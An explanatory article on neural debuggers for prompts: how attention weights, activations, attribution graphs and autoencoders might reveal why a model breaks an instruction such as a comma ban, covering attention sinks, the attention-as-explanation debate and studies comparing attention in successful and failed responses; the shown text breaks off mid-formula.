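# Neural debuggers: using a language model's attention and internal activations to debug prompts

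## What a neural debugger would read and do

A neural debugger uses a language model's internal signals to help someone find and fix a fault in a prompt. A language model is a program that takes in a prompt, which may hold instructions, documents, examples and a question, and continues it with a response, produced one small piece at a time. When the response is wrong or unwanted, the prompt's writer has to find out why, edit the wording and check the edit. This is called prompt debugging. Most people do it by black-box testing, which means they judge a prompt only by its outputs. A neural debugger would also let them examine the computation between the prompt and the output. Parts of such a tool exist, mostly as research software, but it is not yet clear whether they lead to better edits than rewording the prompt and running it again.

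In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (March 2026), Beck, Gehring and colleagues use "neural debugger" to mean a language model they trained to imitate a Python debugger, not a tool for debugging prompts.

### One failing prompt

One prompt in IFEval, a common test of instruction following, asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style and ends with "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this prompt to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The response began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. A short program can catch this error without human judgment and, according to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), can check all 25 types of instruction in IFEval's 541 prompts.

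Prompt writers usually respond to a problem by rewording the prompt and running it again. They move the ban to the top, put it in capitals, state it twice, or ask for short sentences instead. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 at work and surveyed 50, of whom 81% said they often or always try out fixes when a prompt goes wrong. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes a more orderly version of the same loop: detect the problem, gather test cases and scoring rules, look for patterns in the errors, then refine and test again.

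Ordinary programmers work much the same way, even though they have had real debuggers for decades. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) cites one study in which 11 professionals edited and ran their code seven times on average before they fixed a defect, and another in which developers did not use the debugger in 91% of their sessions. A neural debugger has to improve on this loop of editing and running, which takes little effort, works on any model, and measures what the writer cares about.

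What the loop lacks is a cause. Tan and colleagues point out that similar behaviour can come from different internal faults, and for the comma there are at least four candidates:

- The model overlooked the ban, which had next to no effect on the computation.
- The ban had an effect, but something else outweighed it, such as the pull of an ornate style that is normally full of commas.
- The model misread the ban, for instance as a rule about the list of cities only.
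- The model picked up the ban correctly but lacks the ability to write this kind of text without commas.

Each calls for a different edit, and the last for none, since no wording will help.

An experiment by Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, shows that a model can break the same instruction in two ways that look identical in the output. Rana put 2,500 questions with one natural single-word answer to the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and forbade it to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of its answers where the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. Rana then measured how the ban changed that probability. Among the high-probability prompts, the ban lowered it by 0.90 on average when the model complied but by only 0.19 when it failed, so in those failures the instruction had an effect, but too weak a one. Among the low-probability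 prompts where the model failed, the ban *raised* the word's probability, by 0.41 on average. Some of the gap between successes and failures follows from the definition of failure, as Rana notes, but the change of direction does not. Stating the ban more forcefully might help with the first kind of failure, while for the second the better edit may be to stop naming the word.

Black-box methods can sometimes identify a lack of ability. Shbita and colleagues asked Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in GraphQL. It got about 20% right, and optimising the prompt raised that only to 27%. When they added the test data to the model's training material, accuracy rose to 96%. The model could evidently produce such queries but had seen too few of them. The diagnosis is sound, but it required further training, which few prompt writers can carry out.

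More often people guess. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on 358 software tasks with added rules, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. Even the best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, kept only 70.1% of the individual rules and passed every check on only 19.0% of the tasks. *ANCHOR* also sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to rules the model had not perceived, 21.9% to rules it had given low priority and 5.2% to limited ability, with the rest spread over misunderstanding, partial compliance and interference from the surrounding software. These categories come close to the four candidates above. But a language model assigned the labels by reading each rule and the verdict on it, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the labels are not observations of the tested model's internal state. It is quite possible that a rule labelled "not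 perceived" was perceived and outweighed.

The fault can also lie in the check. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes a model that was told to write a haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but the model's visible reasoning before it did, and the rule applied to the whole output. Looking inside the model would not fix this, because the prompt's writer has to decide what the rule covers.

### From a prompt to the next token

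To understand what a neural debugger could read, readers need to know roughly what happens between the prompt and the comma. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as follows.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. A comma is a token too. A learned table then supplies a list of numbers for each token, and these lists pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the model that Rana studied. The list at a given layer and token position is an activation. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither replaces the activation. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on:

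activation after the layer = activation before + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared pathway that every part of the model reads from and writes to. That makes it the natural place to take measurements.

Attention is the only step in which the ban on commas, near the end of the request, can influence the position where the model is about to write its next token. The work is divided among many parallel units, the attention heads. Each head computes

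softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token position. The head makes them by multiplying the activations by three matrices of learned numbers, so every position gets a query (its row in Q), a key (its row in K) and a value (its row in V). The superscript T means K's rows and columns are swapped. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of positions, calculated by multiplying one position's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A high score means the query and key match well. Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. Longer queries and keys tend to give larger scores, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range.

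Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the scores at the current position are 2 for "commas", 1 for "Shakespearean" and 0 for "Japan", and we ignore all other tokens, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the values of the three positions in those proportions, and another learned matrix converts the sum into the list that goes into the residual stream. In models that write text, later positions get a weight of zero because a token may depend only on what comes before it.

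The MLP takes the activation x at one position and computes W_down · f(W_upᵀ · x), where W_up and W_down are learned matrices and f is a simple non-linear function. Benz and colleagues explain that the columns of W_up are commonly interpreted as patterns, and the columns of W_down as what the model adds to the residual stream when a pattern matches. Much of what a model has learned about facts and phrasing seems to enter the computation through the MLP, and it can conflict with an instruction that attention has brought in.

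After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Tan and colleagues compared the logit of the comma with that of the token "and", which would have kept the response within the rule. If the difference is zero, both tokens are equally likely, and each extra point in the comma's favour multiplies its odds relative to "and" by e. Explaining why the model ignored the instruction therefore means explaining why the difference was positive at that position.

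The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer and see which tokens rank highest there. Benz and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL, an older model, using the words "Elon Musk was born in". No token related to South Africa ranked in the top ten until layer 39, where "Cape" ranked eighth. At layer 42, "South" ranked first.

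### Matching a software debugger to the model

A software debugger lets a programmer stop a program at a chosen line, step through it, and inspect or change its variables. Beck and colleagues list these operations for Python, along with the call stack, the record of which function called which. Most of these debugger features have a counterpart inside a transformer.

| In a software debugger | In a neural debugger | State of the counterpart |
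|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint | A chosen token position and layer | Works in research software |
| Watched variable | The strength of a feature, or a description of an activation in words | Works, with uncertain accuracy |
| Stack trace | A path of influence from prompt tokens to a logit | Works as an estimate |
| Comparison of two versions | Activations under the old and the new prompt | Works in controlled experiments; proposed for everyday edits |
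| Changing a value mid-run | Overwriting or rescaling an activation | Works in research software |

Stopping the model is the easy part, and *Undercurrent* (2026) surveys the software libraries for doing it. TransformerLens names points in the computation where a researcher can attach code to copy or change the activations. NNsight lets researchers do this on models that run on someone else's machines. The run also has to be repeatable, so Tan and colleagues had their models always choose the top-scoring token, whereas chat products usually choose tokens partly at random.

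Deciding where to stop is harder. The place is obvious for a forbidden comma, but a summary that misses the point has no single wrong token. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the earliest token at which a response went wrong, then had people check the proposals. They also required a replacement token that fixed the response. Of 265 failures on IFEval, 20.8% passed all their filters, so a breakpoint at one token suits a minority of failures, even on a test made of clear-cut rules. Some tools avoid this problem by stopping at a coarser level. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) offers breakpoints and live prompt editing between a coding agent's actions, but it does not show the model's internals.

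Unlike a program variable, which has a name and meaning chosen by a programmer, an activation is a long list of unnamed numbers, so a neural debugger needs a tool to translate it. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active features, each of which can have a label such as "punctuation". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer one, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from that description. If the description at the position just before the comma mentioned a ban on punctuation, it would be unlikely that the model had overlooked the ban. A description that didn't mention the ban would be weaker evidence that the model had overlooked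 it, because the NLA may have left it out.

The attribution graph is the closest equivalent to a stack trace. Tan and colleagues start from the difference between the two logits and work backwards, dividing it among the activations of each layer until they reach the tokens of the prompt. In the comma case, this pointed to the word "commas", which had too little influence in the small model. A stack trace is an exact record of a single chain of function calls, whereas an attribution graph estimates the contributions of many paths that act at once in a transformer. Tan and colleagues remove the weak nodes and links so that a person can read the graph.

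Developers seem to most lack a way to compare two versions of a prompt. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 86% of those who rated the question said it would be very or extremely helpful to know which part of a change made two prompt versions behave differently. None of the 72 tools they examined addresses this, though none of them was built to read a model's internals. Rana's experiment shows that such a comparison is possible under controlled conditions. With the ban in place, the prompts that would succeed and those that would fail looked alike up to layer 21 and separated in layers 22 to 27. The comparison was easy because the two versions differed by one fixed sentence and only the position where the answer begins mattered. Everyday edits move paragraphs and change the prompt's length, so a tool would have to work out which positions in the two versions correspond.

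Of the five functions, changing a value mid-run has had working tools the longest, including *LM-Debugger*, by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Transformer Debugger*. A tool by Benz and colleagues, which builds on *LM-Debugger*, lets a user switch off one of the MLP's stored lists or raise it to the strength of the strongest list in its layer. This function comes closest to testing a diagnosis. If the ban was outweighed, weakening whatever outweighed it should remove the comma. But this doesn't show how to fix the prompt. Someone who writes prompts for a model behind a company's interface can change only the text, so they have to translate a finding about activations back into words.

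So far there are mainly proposals for that last step. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that highlights the words, sentences or paragraphs with the most influence on an output and lets the user edit the prompt and rerun it immediately. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the platform underneath that tool for debugging prompts. After the release of NLAs, the blogger agairola reported in *First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years* that he or she had built a rough prompt debugger on top of them in five days. Tan and colleagues suggest that writers use attribution to choose which segment of a prompt to revise. A writer who learns that "commas" had too little influence knows where to revise, but still has to rerun the prompt to find out whether to move the word, repeat it or replace it with "write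 in short plain sentences".

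## Theory: what attention weights can and cannot show

Attention weights are the easiest of a language model's internal numbers to show to a prompt writer. The model computes them anyway, and a tool can shade each word of the prompt by its weight. If a prompt bans commas and the word "commas" is only faintly shaded when the model writes one, it looks as if the model did not use that instruction. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes the usual research procedure, which is to extract the weights from every head, pick out the largest and trace them as relations between tokens.

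An attention weight only sets how much a head takes from a position. It doesn't show what information the head takes, which way that information pushes the output, or what later layers do with it. So the fact that a model attended to a word doesn't establish that the word caused the output.

### Weight times value

A head adds up the weighted values before a matrix converts the sum, but converting each value first and adding afterwards gives the same result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write a head's output at position i as

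output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here α_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j is the activation at j. The learned parameters W_V and b_V turn an activation into a value, and the matrix W_O maps that value into the residual stream's space. The result, f(x_j), is what the head would add to the residual stream if it gave position j all of its weight. An attention heatmap shows α but not f(x_j).

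Suppose that, just before the model writes the comma, a head reads from three tokens: the start marker that many models add to every text, "Shakespearean", and "commas". Real transformed values have thousands of entries, but this example uses two.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value | Weight × value | Length of weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
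| "Shakespearean" | 0.20 | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| "commas" | 0.10 | (−3, −4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 |

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A heatmap would shade the start marker darkest, although it contributes least. "Shakespearean" has less than a third of the marker's weight but contributes about 14 times as much.

Length is the correction that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, and it still misses something. "Shakespearean" and "commas" point in nearly opposite directions, so they partly cancel, and the head's output is (0.57, 0.20). Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the measure:

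contribution of j = α_ij × (length of f(x_j) / length of the output) × cos(output, f(x_j))

The cosine is 1 if two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to 1, but individual contributions can be negative or greater than 1. In the example they are 0.11 for the marker, 1.58 for "Shakespearean" and −0.69 for "commas". The ban opposes the style but is outweighed by it. This is one candidate explanation for the comma, and the weights of 0.20 and 0.10 don't show it.

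The gap between a token's attention weight and its contribution depends on the kind of token. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's transformed value vectors are short, and they tend to be shorter when the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A heatmap of attention weights is therefore most misleading for markers and punctuation. It is less distorted for content words, though their transformed value vectors also differ in length.

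Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the text. If a ranking is good, deleting the top tokens should make prediction much worse, while deleting the bottom ones should have little effect. Contribution weights beat the alternatives at every deletion rate, and raw attention weights came last. However, the test measures prediction of the text as a whole, and a token can matter a great deal for that without having anything to do with one particular comma.

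### Attention sinks

The weight of 0.70 on the start marker is, if anything, low. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it attracts a very large share of attention but carries little information, and the first token is usually the sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured this in Meta's Llama 3.1 models in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). In the largest model (405 billion parameters), 78% of the 16,128 attention heads put, on average, at least 80% of their weight on the first token. In the smallest (8 billion), 46% did.

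Attention sinks arise because softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing. They argue that such idle heads keep the model from mixing information across tokens too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a sentence, the change spread much further through the activations without the start marker.

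Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a sink is unavoidable for some tasks. In the task used for the proof, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. If a single attention layer gave ordinary tokens noticeable weight at a position without the trigger, it would have to shrink those tokens' values to almost nothing to output zero there. It then could not output their average when the trigger came. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, which has no content. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a layer whose weights need not add up to 1 and which solves the same task without a sink.

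The same shade in an attention heatmap can mean different things in different models, because some newer designs change how attention is distributed. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that can reduce a head's output. This cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS includes an extra score in each head's softmax and then discards the resulting weight, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1.

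Hiding the first token does not solve the problem, because rescaling the remaining weights can make an idle head look as if it attends strongly to the ban on commas. For example, if a head puts 0.97 of its attention on the start marker, 0.02 on "commas" and 0.01 on everything else, a tool that drops the marker and rescales the rest will show 0.67 on "commas".

Not every sink is idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in models that process images. In one kind, the sink's value is close to zero and the head does nothing, while in the other, the value has a normal length and the head copies the same information to many positions. The attention maps look alike, so they had to examine the values and the resulting updates to tell the two apart. Sinks also vary among models that take both images and text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs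 Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in most of the models with sinks, sinks within the image took 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. In Gemma-4, however, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the direction of the output considerably. In text models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone find that the first token's value tends to point against those of the other tokens, so a sink may cancel stray information as well as take up spare weight.

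### Mixing across layers and heads

A heatmap labels each position with its token. The label is accurate before the first layer, but each layer then copies information between positions, so the activation at a token such as "commas" soon depends on all the tokens before it.

An attention weight can depend on information that the words alone don't reveal. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head at "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the position of "a", and the later head responded to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

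In the same way, a head in an early layer might copy the ban on commas to the full stop that ends the instruction, or to a marker that closes the user's request, and later heads could read it from there. The word "commas" would then receive little attention in the later layers even though the ban had reached the output.

One remedy is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the combined map as the product over all layers of (A + I)/2, where A is a layer's table of attention weights and I represents the part of the residual stream that stays at the same position. Rollout follows indirect routes, but it ignores the values and the MLPs. It also needs a single table per layer, which means merging the heads first.

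Barbero and colleagues derive a limit that is more useful for a debugger. The effect of a small change in one token on a later activation is at most a constant times a sum over all routes between the two positions, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Tiny weights along every route from the ban therefore limit its influence, but large weights don't guarantee that it has any. The limit may be loose because the constant can be large. The derivation also treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out the ban's effect on where other heads attend.

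Averaging attention over heads can also hide what a single head does. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer. If one of them gives "commas" a weight of 0.90 and the other 31 give it none, the average is 0.028, which would hardly show on a heatmap. The average also counts each head equally, although some write far more into the residual stream than others. In Rana's experiment on forbidden words, the average attention to the forbidden word was almost the same whether the model obeyed or not (0.012 against 0.011), but that doesn't rule out a difference in a few heads.

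A head's queries and keys set where it attends, while its values separately set what information it copies. Luger and colleagues give an example from a poem in which a head at the word "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", several lines earlier. By splitting the attention score into contributions from labelled features, they found that the head was matching the "ee" sound in the two words. The head copied the line break, which made another line break more likely. A reader of the heatmap would see a link between "gleam" and an empty space, and would have to guess why the head attended there and what it copied.

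For a prompt writer, what a head passes on from a token matters more than how much weight it gives that token. Two heads could both give "commas" a weight of 0.6, but one might pass on that commas are forbidden and the other only that the text is about commas. The second head might even make a comma more likely.

### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention weights predates most of these findings and concerns simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the network's states, and the model made its prediction directly from that average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

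They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the word's representation changes slightly, and the change in the output after deleting the word. The agreement was weak. The rank correlation with the gradient was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

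Next they shuffled the weights at random, which often hardly changed the prediction. Finally, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model's largest weight was on "waste", but a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same 1% probability of a positive review. They argued that if both heatmaps fit the prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

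In a long prompt, a head's output does not determine its attention weights. When the head's values have 128 entries, another set of weights gives the same output if it meets 129 conditions, one for each entry and one to keep the total at 1. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 weights, so infinitely many sets of weights meet these conditions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce the replacements. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

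Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on recurrent networks of the same type, using only tasks with two possible answers:

- **Equal weights.** They fixed all weights at the same value. On the two news tasks the model did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so swapping the weights there could not prove much. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
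- **Random variation.** They trained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For diabetes they already varied a lot in the negative cases, which made the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable.
- **Transfer.** They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with them, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
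- **A trained opponent.** They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights could not move as far from the originals as in the text-by-text search. In the transfer test on film reviews the opponent's weights scored only 0.700, worse than equal weights.

Both arguments are partly right. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with clearly different weights, and they advise against treating a heatmap as the only faithful explanation of a decision. They also showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, since another model can use the information they hold about which words matter. Later work narrowed both claims. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train models with the same predictions but different weights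 for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Serrano and Smith (2019), as summarised in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), found that a weight multiplied by its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone.

Neither side of the original dispute tested a transformer that writes text, but one of Jain and Wallace's results still applies. When they replaced the recurrent network, a BiLSTM, with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM had blended the words before attention weighted them. A transformer blends its tokens in every layer, so there is little reason to expect its heatmaps to be more faithful than a BiLSTM's.

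### HeadVis and what a head does

If one heatmap is ambiguous, a debugger might do better to know in advance what each head does. A tool could then report that a head that normally carries prohibitions was idle. Anthropic released HeadVis in May 2026 to explore how far heads can be labelled by function. It plots all of a model's heads by simple statistics so that unusual ones stand out. For a chosen head, it shows the texts from a large, varied collection in which that head attends most strongly. It also groups similar queries, keys and outputs, and splits single attention weights into contributions from labelled features. The published code, *headvis*, leaves out the first position when finding a head's largest weights, so that the usual attention sink doesn't fill the display.

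Luger and colleagues examined four kinds of head in Claude Haiku 3.5, and the poetry head was the easiest. Earlier research had found that the second helps measure the width of a line of text. On varied data, it also joined the pieces of long words and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". It joined the parts of years only from 1000 to 1986. They found this limit by trying one year after another, because neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed it.

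The third head seems to pick out whatever content the model is about to repeat, including the next speaker in a dialogue, though Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced that this is a single behaviour. Earlier work had described it as the head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question.

The head from the "Ivory" example was the hardest. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head at the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Yet many of the real texts that activated the head did not clearly fit this pattern, so they regard the pattern as only part of what the head does.

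They find that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. This is a problem for prompt debugging, where the task is often a single prompt. A head that attends to the word "commas" in one failing request may seem to track prohibitions but turn out to track repeated nouns.

Luger and colleagues see four obstacles. Researchers don't yet know what the natural units of attention are, so they use heads as a substitute. One head can do several unrelated jobs, as the line-width head does. Luger and colleagues also suspect that several heads can share one job, but they have not confirmed this in any real language model. Even the right unit may be hard to describe, because it compares two positions in many dimensions at once, whereas a single neuron in an MLP writes in only one direction. They also looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which would miss a rule such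 as "attend to the ban if there is one, otherwise to the style". Heads that work over long distances have been studied less, and Luger and colleagues leave the influence of a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) for future work, which may be the largest gap for people who debug long prompts.

### What a debugger may infer from a map

Low weights support firmer conclusions than high ones. If a head gives "commas" a weight near zero at some position, it takes almost nothing directly from "commas" there, unless the value vector is exceptionally large. Concluding that the model overlooked the ban would require low weights in all heads and layers, at every later position that could have passed the ban on. A heatmap of the last position, averaged over heads, provides only a small part of that evidence.

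A high attention weight shows that a head had access to whatever the position held. This makes it less likely that the model completely overlooked the token, provided that the token is not an attention sink and its value vector is not close to zero. The attention map shows neither values nor directions. It also cannot distinguish a ban that the model misread from one that was outweighed by the style, since both can produce the same weights. Nor does the map show a distinctive pattern when the model lacks the ability to follow an instruction.

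Attention patterns may still contain information about failure that a person reading them would miss. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on these patterns to predict whether a code completion would be correct. Its accuracy was 55% to 70%, depending on the task. But predicting a failure doesn't identify which words in the prompt to change. At most, attention patterns can help find those words by suggesting which heads and positions to examine next, either by reading the information they hold or by changing their attention weights and observing the output.

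## Observational studies: attention in successful and failed responses

If too little attention to an instruction causes a model to break it, failed responses should show less attention to the instruction than successful ones. Two groups of researchers made this comparison and got opposite results.

### Too little attention or too much

*When Thinking Fails* investigates why models often follow instructions less well when they reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct met 75.2% of the constraints when it answered directly and 59.0% when it reasoned first. Newer models still show the effect for some rules. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), turning on built-in thinking in five sizes of Qwen3 consistently lowered the pass rate for rules that ban commas or require all-lowercase text, but not for word-count requirements.

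The researchers behind *When Thinking Fails* had GPT-4o pick out the words of each prompt that state a constraint. They then ran the model with and without reasoning and measured, at each step of the answer,

constraint attention = (1/|C|) Σ_{j∈C} a_j

Here C is the set of constraint tokens, |C| is their number, and a_j is the attention weight on token j, averaged over the heads of a layer. They averaged this over the steps of the answer, leaving out the reasoning itself, and compared the two runs:

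drop = constraint attention without reasoning − constraint attention with reasoning

Attention to the constraints fell for most prompts. The average drop was larger for prompts where reasoning hurt the model's compliance than for those where it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. *When Thinking Fails* shows the size of this difference only in charts. The attention measurements cover only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a test whose instructions combine several constraints. The paper calls low constraint attention "predictive" of failure but does not use it to predict any new response.

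A positive drop alone means little, because reasoning adds text and the attention weights in each head add up to 1, so more text leaves less attention for each prompt token. The comparison between helpful and harmful reasoning is better evidence, because both add text and reasoning length had no meaningful relation to success.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that attention to constraints was higher in failed responses than in successful ones. They took problems that a model had already solved and added five constraints that its correct solution already met, such as a minimum number of sentences or a word to avoid. The model should have been able to solve these problems again, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 86.5% of the mathematics problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7%. In one problem, Claude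 had to add up the crabs that three people owned, in at least 18 sentences and without the word "metal". It correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

When Qi and colleagues reworded the problems to the same length without adding constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 92.7% of them, so rewording alone accounts for about half of its loss.

To measure attention, they took for each head the smallest set T of tokens that together hold at least 50% of the attention, and calculated

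score = (|T ∩ S| / |T|) / (|S| / N)

S is the set of constraint tokens and N is the number of tokens in the context, including the response so far. A score of 2 means that constraint tokens are twice as common among the most attended tokens as in the whole context. Qi and colleagues averaged the score over all heads in the last four layers. Across seven models on mathematics problems, failed responses scored higher than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end of the response. The size of this gap, too, appears only in a chart. Qi and colleagues did not test whether the score predicts failure on new problems.

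### Why the results point in opposite directions

The two studies define failure differently. In *When Thinking Fails*, a response fails if it breaks a constraint. Qi and colleagues count a response as a failure if its answer to the problem is wrong, even if it meets every constraint. When they required certain keywords, their models met more than 94% of these requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Because the definitions differ, both findings could be true. Too little attention to a constraint might lead the model to break it, and too much might leave too little attention for solving the problem.

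*When Thinking Fails* compares two runs of the same prompt, whereas Qi and colleagues compare responses to different problems. Harder problems could lead to both more wrong answers and a different spread of attention, without one causing the other.

The two metrics can move in opposite directions even for the same response. Suppose an attention head processes a prompt with two constraint tokens, once in a short context and once in a long one.

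| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context | 10 | 40 |
| Weights on the two constraint tokens | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.26 and 0.04 |
| Largest weight on any other token | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Constraint attention (*When Thinking Fails*) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Constraint tokens among those holding 50% | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Score (Qi and colleagues) | 2.5 | 10 |

Constraint attention falls by a quarter, but the score quadruples because constraint tokens make up 5% of the longer context instead of 20%, while their share of the top tokens stays the same. Constraint tokens also make up a smaller share of the context as a response grows, which may partly explain why the score rose over time in both successful and failed responses. If failed responses ran longer than successful ones, this alone would give them higher scores near the end.

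The metrics also use different layers, and neither accounts for what the heads pass on. Attention sinks also affect both metrics. If a head puts more than half of its attention on the first token, the set T contains only that token, and the head's score is zero however it divides the rest. Many heads in current models do this, so a minority of heads may determine the average score.

The two results suggest opposite edits to a prompt. If the model gives a constraint too little attention, the writer might repeat it just before the answer or switch off reasoning. If the model gives it too much, the writer might delete constraints that the response would meet anyway, or ask for the solution first and the required format in a second request. But the writer can tell from the output whether the model violated a constraint or got the problem wrong, and so can choose between these edits without measuring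 attention.

Sometimes neither edit is right. One IFEval prompt asks for a hotel advertisement without commas and tells the model to repeat the request first. In *When Thinking Fails*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the ban in its reasoning and wrote the advertisement without commas, but it also copied the sentence that told it to repeat the request, and that sentence contains a comma. The model had clearly noticed the ban, so the useful edit would be to mark exactly which text to repeat.

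### Predicting failure from attention

A debugger needs a signal that works on responses it has not seen before. Katzy and colleagues, who trained a classifier on the attention patterns of code models, tested this directly. They did not decide in advance which tokens should matter. They treated each head's table of attention weights as an image and trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches, using 72 million such images. They then grouped the patterns of each head into clusters, and the classifier calculated

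prediction = g(c_1, c_2, …, c_H)

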